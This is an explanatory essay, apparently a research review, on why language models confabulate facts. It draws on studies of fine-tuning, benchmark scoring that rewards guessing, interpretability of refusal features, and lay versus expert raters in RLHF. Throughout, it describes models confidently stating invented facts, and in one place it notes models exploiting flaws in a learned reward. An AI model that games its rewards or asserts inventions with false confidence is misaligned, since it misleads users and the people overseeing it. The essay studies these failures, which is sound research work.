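In another experiment, closer to his point, Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With the original answers and early stopping, the model got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, so overall it was right on about 36%, wrong on 22% and declined 41%. Changing the example answers removed more than half of the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by about seven points. With the replacements, longer training did not reduce the accuracy of the answers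 the model gave.

This evidence all comes from one model and one-line answers, and a developer who stops training early may avoid most of the harm the researchers measured. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the same way that unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. If those answers were confident, the model will answer confidently. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta acted on this concern when it trained Llama 3 by matching its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

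This kind of matching requires a developer to find out what the model knows, which the people writing example answers cannot see. Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a fix. Imitation can teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a model that has some internal sign of whether it knows a fact can learn to answer when the sign is strong and abstain when it is weak. Schulman thought models had such a sign, at least for simple questions.

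Schulman's diagnosis is almost the reverse of Diogo Almeida's, although the ChatGPT launch note credits both men. Almeida attributes the fault to optimisation for human preference, the stage at which Schulman thought developers could correct it. They are partly talking about different rewards. Schulman's fix needs a reward that is higher for abstaining than for a wrong answer, while Almeida describes a reward that is lower when a model expresses doubt. Gao expected both effects, because reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to match its confidence to its knowledge, but a learned reward may have flaws that the model exploits.

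### Tests that favour a guess

Developers choose among training methods and candidate models partly by their scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, except that students later learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences. A verifiable reward given only for correct answers creates the same incentive to guess during training.

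A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. The 20% guess then scores 0.2 − 0.8 · 3 = −2.2, and the model does better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and it almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Applying penalties to the same results gives:

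| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 20% guess | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | −0.56 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −2.10 | −0.46 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −6.71 | −1.71 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers, anything above about 0.08 points, would put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of one point, both models score lower than one that abstains on every question. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above that of o4-mini under the same instruction. Its accuracy had been lower before because it abstained on some questions that it would have guessed correctly.

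Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer within each question, so that a model can adjust to it. To test this, they tried a simple remedy for invention on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, though its score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

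This shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject a remedy that works. It doesn't show that any developer has done so, or how much invention in current models comes from such choices. Stating the penalty would not be enough either. All four models without the remedy were told that an error would lose them 3 or 9 points, and they still answered so often that they scored below zero.

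Imitation and training on rewards that never favoured abstention may each explain some of this. Most of the research team worked at OpenAI, and an account that stresses public benchmarks includes less about the rewards that developers choose themselves.

### A refusal that familiarity can switch off

A study of one model's internal activity suggests that training can teach a model to abstain, but only incompletely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people. It broke the model's activity into features, patterns that correspond roughly to recognisable concepts. One group of features, active by default when a user asked the assistant a question, led towards a reply that it could not answer. When the question was about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan,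 features for familiar names suppressed this refusal. The refusal stayed active for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up.

They then artificially switched on the features for a known answer, and the model stated that Batkin played chess. This shows that the mechanism affects the model's answers and doesn't merely accompany them.

The model failed in a similar way without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. If they are right, invention should be most common when the subject is familiar but the detail is not, such as a minor episode in the life of a famous general, and less common when nobody has heard of the name.

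The default of declining to answer depends on the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that it comes largely from assistant training and not from pretraining. If so, training after pretraining can do more than preserve or worsen a model's tendency to invent. It can also create a general habit of declining, which the model must suppress to answer. But the work does not establish which stage of training created the habit, or whether raters' preferences strengthened or weakened it. It also covers only one model and a small number of prompts.

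### When the rater is the test

A supporter of the first view can accept nearly all of this but reply that when raters prefer an answer to "I don't know" because they cannot check it, they act like a test that gives no credit for abstaining. Schulman himself said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and according to The Decoder he noted that raters may lack the information to verify a claim. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that might give some credit for abstaining, shows how the two problems can occur together. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

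In one respect, a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from an invented one is worse than a test, because the rater rewards both equally. A test with an answer key gives no credit for a wrong guess, so a model still scores higher by knowing the answer than by inventing one.

The scoring sum can be extended to cover this. Suppose raters accept every correct answer, and the reward is 1 point for an answer they accept, −3 for one they recognise as wrong and 0 for an abstention. If they catch a share d of the wrong answers, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores on average

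0.2 + 0.8 · (1 − d) − 0.8 · d · 3 = 1 − 3.2d

This is −2.2 with perfect checking, as in the earlier example, and 1 with no checking, the same as for a correct answer. It stays above zero as long as raters catch fewer than about 31% of the errors. A developer could therefore apply the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend through lay raters and still train the model to guess.

Both accounts can be true, because pretraining and imitation largely determine how often the base policy invents things, and optimising for raters' preferences then raises or lowers that rate.

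## The view that facts and preferences need different judges

If raters' preferences can raise or lower how often a model invents facts, a developer has to decide whose preferences to use. A third view is that no single group should judge everything, because one rating mixes several questions. Whether a drug dose is correct is a question of fact, and people who can check it should answer it. A pharmacist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether the answer sounds cold or insults someone. On this view, lay raters reward invention largely because developers ask them for one overall verdict, which includes a judgement about truth that they are not qualified to make.

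### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a developer may want raters to play. They may apply the company's standards to cases that the designers have no time to settle. They may supply evidence about the world or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature settles a question without claiming to have discovered the answer.

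A rater's role matters most when the rater and the designer disagree. If the rater was there to apply the designer's own judgement, the designer can overrule them. If the rater was there to give evidence, the designer has reason to reconsider, provided the rater is in a position to know. If the rater had authority, the designer should comply even while believing the rater is wrong.

Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing, instructing, checking and combining raters:

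| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among raters | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
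| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement is suitable | Keep the share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement is suitable | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps a majority vote |

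A developer who mixes the rows can end up with ratings that don't serve their purpose. For example, dropping raters who disagree with the designers makes sense in the first row but ruins a representative sample. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a contractor could take this as a question about company policy, their own knowledge or community standards. A contractor who judges by what the company wants may approve a confident answer that they would have doubted if asked whether it was true.

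Coyne therefore advises developers to split ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. Even helpfulness can be divided into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. He would treat a medication dosage as a question of fact, offensiveness as a question of community standards, and tone as mainly the designers' decision, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.

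He would let the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election, although he accepts that there is a fact of the matter. A single topic can therefore involve both a preference and a fact. A representative panel could decide that the chatbot shouldn't answer, but its vote couldn't change who won.

### The case for a broad population

Defenders of broad rater pools worry that a model can pick up the outlook of the people who shape it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 meant that a model's answers had the same distribution as a group's. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, matched very conservative and liberal Americans about equally well, with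 scores of 0.772 and 0.774. A later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, especially very conservative Americans, with scores of 0.661 and 0.721 respectively. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Training on human feedback shifted the models' answers towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed poorly. These models are long out of date, and the comparison cannot separate the raters' influence from that of the designers' instructions or example answers. The shift is still a reason not to let specialists judge everything, because a pool of doctors and historians would be more educated than the public, and their training doesn't qualify them to speak for the public on abortion or religion.

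*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places when only participants from Asia counted, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everyone in the United States. An all-white group produced higher average satisfaction across the population than a representative group, but left people who were not white worse off. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of cases.

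Kirk and colleagues also make a moral argument, which would hold even if a broader pool of raters did not improve the models. They describe participation as a form of justice that gives an active say to people with specialised knowledge of their own communities' needs. Coyne adds that people can sometimes foresee better than outsiders how an answer would harm them. People without credentials may therefore be the experts on what their communities need and what would harm them.

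Newer work has tried to make the raters used in training more representative. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drew a panel of 145 from the PRISM participants using the kind of lottery that fills citizens' assemblies. The panel matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained small Llama models, of one to eight billion parameters, on the panel's ratings and compared the models' behavior with 75 principles drawn up by a separate representative US panel. These models came closer to the principles than models trained on all the participants' ratings, and the advantage grew with model size.

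The panel nominally matched the US population, but some of its members lived in other countries. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against the related shortcut of assuming that each demographic group has a single viewpoint, although demographic traits help to define and audit a population. Sana and colleagues measured values, so their result is not evidence that a representative panel makes a model more truthful.

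There is some evidence that the public can help choose a model's values without making it less accurate. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public drew up the principles used to train a model. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks, such as mathematics.

The PRISM survey also supports treating facts and values differently. Participants rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with opinions spread widely on either side. Because almost everyone wants factual answers, it is easier to justify having people who can recognise them judge factuality. The participants' own ratings of answers were a less reliable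 guide, because refusals to engage lowered an answer's score. A reward model trained on these ratings might not learn to distinguish such refusals from an honest "I don't know".

### Why numbers do not rescue lay judgement

A different argument for using many lay raters is that their errors might cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose that 11 raters judge independently which of two answers is true, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

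Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of 11. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 raters the figure is about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. It would take about 40 independent raters at 60% to match one specialist who is right 90% of the time. No number of raters at 40% would do it.

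A rater who knows nothing can still score about 50% by guessing. Raters do worse than chance when something, such as a persuasive fabrication, draws them towards the wrong answer.

Raters who are good on average can still fail in this way. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time in the three quarters of comparisons where the truth is fairly plain, and 30% of the time in the rest, which contain a persuasive invention. The average is 60%, as before. Replacing one rater with a majority vote of 11 would raise accuracy on the plain cases to 92% but lower it on the persuasive inventions to 8%. Overall accuracy would still rise, from 60% to 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the general result that a group, however large, can do no better than the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way.

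Developers often collect only one rating per comparison, but the reward model pools ratings from many similar comparisons. If 40% of raters prefer the true answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives the false one a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer instead collects 11 ratings for each pair and keeps only the majority verdict, the false answer wins 75% of the time and its advantage nearly triples, to about 1.12. Coyne's advice that a single verdict is usually enough for facts therefore depends on choosing raters who can check them.

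Condorcet's theorem also assumes that raters err independently. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they may consult the same misleading web page or share a belief that exact figures are a sign of knowledge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the cost with a standard formula from survey statistics:

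effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48.

A bias that raters share does more damage than a loss of precision. Suppose that a fifth of ratings come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The average preference shifts by 3 points, and hiring more people does not correct it, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with the strain of annotation work. Their figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters in this kind of training. A shared preference for assertive wording would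 have the same effect, and recruiting more varied people would help only if they did not share that preference.

The political philosopher David Estlund opposes rule by experts because, he argues, nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object. This objection is weaker for a drug dose than for a national election, because a developer can test raters on questions with established answers. But it is a good reason to distrust credentials. A person is qualified to judge a factual claim if they can check it, and a careful lay rater with a reference book open may be able to do so when a professor of history relying on memory cannot. Experiments are needed to measure how large the gap between lay and expert raters is in practice.

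### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether a rating records a judgement the rater holds, as both halves of the split assume. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the rater had no real preference. Because they selected cases for inconsistency, these figures do not show how common such ratings are. PRISM participants also saw several answers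 side by side when they opened a conversation, so a score may partly reflect the other answers shown.

They found similar swings in a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

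To see whether this affected the final labels, the researchers measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of their scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took their majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

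They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm labels. That percentage seems to combine the two counts, since 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If so, removing inconsistent raters flips about 11%. The measure of consistency is also open to question, because requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, and a rater who carefully distinguishes between them can look inconsistent. The labels also rate how harmful requests are, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often raters misjudge whether an answer is true.

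One of the PRISM cases involves a fact. Someone asked whether it is permissible to bury a geocache, a container that players of an outdoor treasure hunt look for, and one rater gave the same accurate explanation scores of 89 and 15. Anyone can look up the rules of geocaching and discard the 15, but there is no similar way to settle the score when a rater wavers over whether a reply about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Unstable ratings are therefore a more serious problem for the argument from representation than for the argument from checking, because a representative sample is of little use if the people in it have no settled views.

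Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that raters may not notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 trials the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Some participants may have trusted the page. Even so, the example matters to developers who ask raters for written reasons, because a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the rater checked anything.

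Ghafouri and colleagues, like Coyne, recommend separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. They would also let raters say that they are unsure. This option could matter a great deal for confabulation, because a rater who has to choose between two biographies of an unfamiliar person will record a preference even if they have no idea which is true.

### Medical advice as a hard case

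The split between facts and preferences is easy to apply to a dosage or a greeting, but harder to apply to how much doubt a medical answer should express, which depends partly on the evidence and partly on taste. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

Suppose a rash clears up without treatment in 70% of cases. A doctor can reject "it will clear up" as too confident and "nobody can say" as not confident enough. But "about seven in ten people recover without treatment" and "it usually goes away by itself, though not always" both fit the evidence, so the choice between them looks like a matter of taste, on which patients should have more say than doctors.

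But whether "usually" is accurate depends on what readers take it to mean. If most patients understand it as 95%, the sentence misleads them, even if every dermatologist approves it. Patients are the best source of evidence about how they understand it. A developer could ask specialists for the correct figure, ask lay readers what figure they took from the answer, and compare the two. The lay readers would then help check the facts without needing to know any medicine.

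The advice also combines fact and value. Let p be the chance that the rash needs treatment, L the harm of leaving it untreated, and c the cost and trouble of seeing a doctor. A visit is worthwhile if p · L > c, or equivalently if p > c/L. Specialists can estimate p and know what an untreated rash can lead to, but it is for the patient to judge how bad those consequences would be compared with a day's lost pay. If p is 5%, a patient who considers the harm 30 times as bad as the visit should go, while one who considers it only 10 times as bad has reason to wait, since 5% is above 1/30 but below 1/10. If a panel recorded only which answer it preferred, the record would not show whether its members disagreed about the medicine or about the value of a day's work.

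Developers eventually have to combine the separate ratings, because training requires ranking one answer above another. Coyne leaves open how much weight each rating should have and suggests that the same three roles apply to that decision. A simple average can favor a false answer over a correct one. A warm but false answer that scores 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for tone averages 0.6, while a blunt, correct answer that scores 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55. A developer could avoid this by counting tone only among answers that meet a minimum standard of accuracy. But a model could meet that standard by only telling every patient to see a doctor, so somebody would still have to judge whether the answer was useful.

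## Do lay raters miss errors that experts catch?

Letting qualified people judge facts makes sense only if they catch errors that lay raters miss. Lay raters do miss many errors. In one experiment, crowdworkers marked about 4% of ordinary model answers as factually wrong, while researchers who checked a sample found errors in about 20%. But the main experiments compare lay raters with careful or well-educated people, not with specialists in the subject, so they are better evidence about the effect of effort than about the effect of subject knowledge.

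### What raters mark down

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, studied what influences the single score that raters give an answer. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the same sources. The raters were native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and all had perfect approval records.

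One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting information in the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

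Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

The first view predicts this pattern, since a model trained on such scores loses more by declining to answer than by answering falsely. The raters also agreed more about refusals than about facts. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for facts, where 1 is perfect agreement. That fits Diogo Almeida's claim that people easily see when a model is unsure but have more trouble seeing when it is wrong.

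Factual errors may have had little weight in the overall scores because raters didn't notice them, rather than because raters were indifferent to truth. A different group checked the texts for errors. That group also gave overall scores after checking, and for almost every kind of error, their scores were more strongly related to the errors. Raters seem to give mistakes more weight when they have been asked to look for them.

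Even when raters are asked about facts separately, other flaws in an answer may still affect their judgement of its facts. To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues replaced some answers with answers to a different question. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression, which influences their answers to the specific questions.

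### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers with instructions that the raters could not see. They told the models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, in simple words, or in technical language. The 1,500 answers came from the same four models and from Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF.

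One question was how to make sloe gin. With no instruction about tone, the model Command 52B gave a cheerful recipe that described sloes as "prune plums", a different fruit. When instructed to be cautious, it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and outlined how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater unfamiliar with sloes would probably find the first answer more useful.

The tone might have changed the real number of errors as well as the number that raters noticed, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. They call these checks "expert" annotations, in quotation marks, and acknowledge that they are not strictly unbiased. They were experts only in the sense of being careful, since nothing qualified them specially to judge cookery or product specifications. The results for factual errors, leaving out answers that raters had marked as refusals,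 were:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in | Largest share of errors the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which assumes that the researchers' sample was typical. The result is an upper limit because some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct) was therefore at least 91% for authoritative answers.

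The evidence for a gap between crowdworkers and researchers is stronger than the evidence for an effect of tone. If the researchers divided their 300 checks evenly, they examined about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The drop in the crowdworkers' rate of reported errors, from 4.3% to 2.2%, amounts to about six answers. But crowdworkers also reported fewer errors in more assertive answers when the researchers grouped the answers by how assertive a third set of raters found them, rather than by the style requested in the instructions.

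The crowdworkers were probably also better individually than the table suggests. Each answer's result combined four raters by majority, with ties counted as half, so one person who spotted a mistake was outvoted by three who had not. If raters err independently, each with probability q of catching an error, this rule catches a share of

3q² − 2q³

Individual raters would then catch about 30% of errors where the combined rate is 21%, and about 18% where it is 9%. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote catches fewer errors than the individual raters do when each rater misses more than half of them.

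In the earlier calculation, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scored 1 − 3.2d, where d is the share of wrong answers that raters catch. At the catch rates in the table, it would score about −0.8 in a cautious tone, 0.3 in an ordinary tone and 0.7 in an authoritative one. Even with a penalty of 3 points for each error caught, these ratings would reward the model for guessing in a more confident tone.

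The researchers counted the fewest errors in the cautious answers, and they attribute this to the answers being shorter and making fewer factual claims. Yet these answers received the lowest quality scores, and raters marked 24% of them as refusals, compared with 3.5% of answers written without instructions.

Across the experiment, perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation with assertiveness alone can't establish that raters reward an assertive tone, because a good answer may also strike them as more assertive. But authoritative instructions raised quality scores slightly, which suggests that tone has some effect of its own.

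Hosking and colleagues also checked whether training had passed this preference on to a model. At the same level of perceived quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B sounded less assertive. Both had been trained on human preferences, but only Llama 2 had its own answers scored during training. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and it is weak because the two models also differed in size, maker and training data. Still, people rated Command 52B well even though it sounded less assertive.

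### Crowdworkers and graduates

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were false. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. They read every answer and edited those that did not fit the description.

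Many of the planted errors were confabulations in the strict sense. Minor errors were mostly wrong numbers or invented names, such as John Zen, a professional recommended as a meditation partner. Major errors included false facts and bad advice. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day, seminars by a Dr. Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The lay raters were 377 US workers on Mechanical Turk, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. They made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the answers and could declare a tie. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who judged 200 of the same comparisons. The researchers did not choose them for knowledge of stress or any other topic in the questions, and had left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. The experiment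 therefore compares crowdworkers with educated generalists.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each kind of answer starts at 1000, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses. The ratings imply an expected score for answer A against answer B of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a tie counts as half a win. Crowdworkers' choices gave long correct answers a rating of 1091, long answers with several major errors 1025, and short correct answers 970. The graduates' choices gave 1162, 892 and 1029. The crowdworkers therefore ranked the short correct answers below the badly wrong ones, and the graduates ranked them above. In expected scores, the ratings imply:

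| Correct answer | Compared with a long answer containing | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | One minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Long | Several minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Long | Several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short | One minor error | 35% | 35% |
| Short | Several minor errors | 41% | 51% |
| Short | Several major errors | 42% | 69% |

The graduates were much better than the crowdworkers at rejecting major errors. The groups barely differed when the error was a single invented name or wrong number. Both usually chose a long answer with one small invention over a short, entirely correct answer.

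The graduates' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. With 200 comparisons, each kind of answer appeared in only about 33, so its rating is uncertain by tens of points. The 270-point gap between correct answers and major errors is too large to be due to chance, but the graduates could be somewhat better or worse at noticing one small error than the table suggests. The percentages are also predicted from the ratings rather than counted directly. With 66 possible pairings, the graduates saw each one only about three times.

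The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of reward. A reward model that reproduced the crowdworkers' choices would therefore score the short correct answer about 0.3 below the long one with major errors, while one that reproduced the graduates' choices would score it about 0.8 above. Graduates would have to make about 30% of the judgements for the short correct answer to score higher, which is close to the tipping point of one third in the earlier hypothetical example.

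Both groups preferred a long correct answer to everything else, so their ratings do not reward a model for inventing details when it can write one. The danger arises when the model can produce only about 50 correct words. Even the graduates' ratings would then encourage it to add an invented name and figure rather than stop there. For either group, the reward is about 0.6 higher for the answer with one minor error than for the short correct one.

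Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, as Coyne and others recommend. The graduates were good, though not perfect, at identifying factual errors. The crowdworkers hardly distinguished between short correct answers and short answers with several major errors, rating them 963 and 955 for accuracy. Those ratings imply that the correct answer would win about 51% of comparisons on accuracy alone. Separate ratings can stop tone from outweighing accuracy when the ratings are combined, but they do not make raters check the facts.

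Agreement between the two groups on the original comparisons was also very low, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups often declared ties, which may partly explain the low agreement. Still, the result gives developers little reason to treat crowdworkers as a cheaper substitute for graduates.

### Trained staff and the general public

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gap between two groups of working annotators. The internal group consisted of highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of annotation training. The external group came from the general public. Both groups compared 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, and either chose the better answer or rated the two as equal. The subjects included general knowledge, logic and mathematics.

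The groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time. They chose opposite answers in 4.5% of cases, or about nine pairs, so in most of their disagreements one group saw a difference where the other saw none. This would weaken the signal a reward model receives from the public but seldom reverse it.

Yan and colleagues also compared both groups with GPT-4, which agreed with the internal staff on 64% of 85 examples and with the external annotators on 44%. The team had deliberately concentrated on examples where the two human groups disagreed, so these percentages don't measure general rates of agreement. The main text of the paper presents the 64% without this qualification. It also calls the internal staff "domain experts", although the appendix describes training in annotation, not in the subjects of the questions.

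Nobody established which answers were correct, so GPT-4's closer agreement with the trained staff might mean that both were more accurate, or that both had a similar idea of what a good answer looks like. The comparison shows that training and selection change raters' verdicts, but not that they make those verdicts more accurate.

### Physicians and other specialists

Some studies compare lay raters with real specialists, mostly in health, but they usually measure something other than missed errors. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring missed errors in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

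The physicians clearly distinguished between the three models, rating ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency and lowest on potential harm. Lay people rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. A model trained only on ease of reading might learn to leave out information that a doctor would want included.

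Physicians rated accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three answers may be equally easy to understand but differ in accuracy, so equal marks for clarity don't show that a lay rater missed errors. The lay group was also young, averaging about 25 years old, and only Claude's answers had a fixed length limit, which may have affected how complete they seemed.

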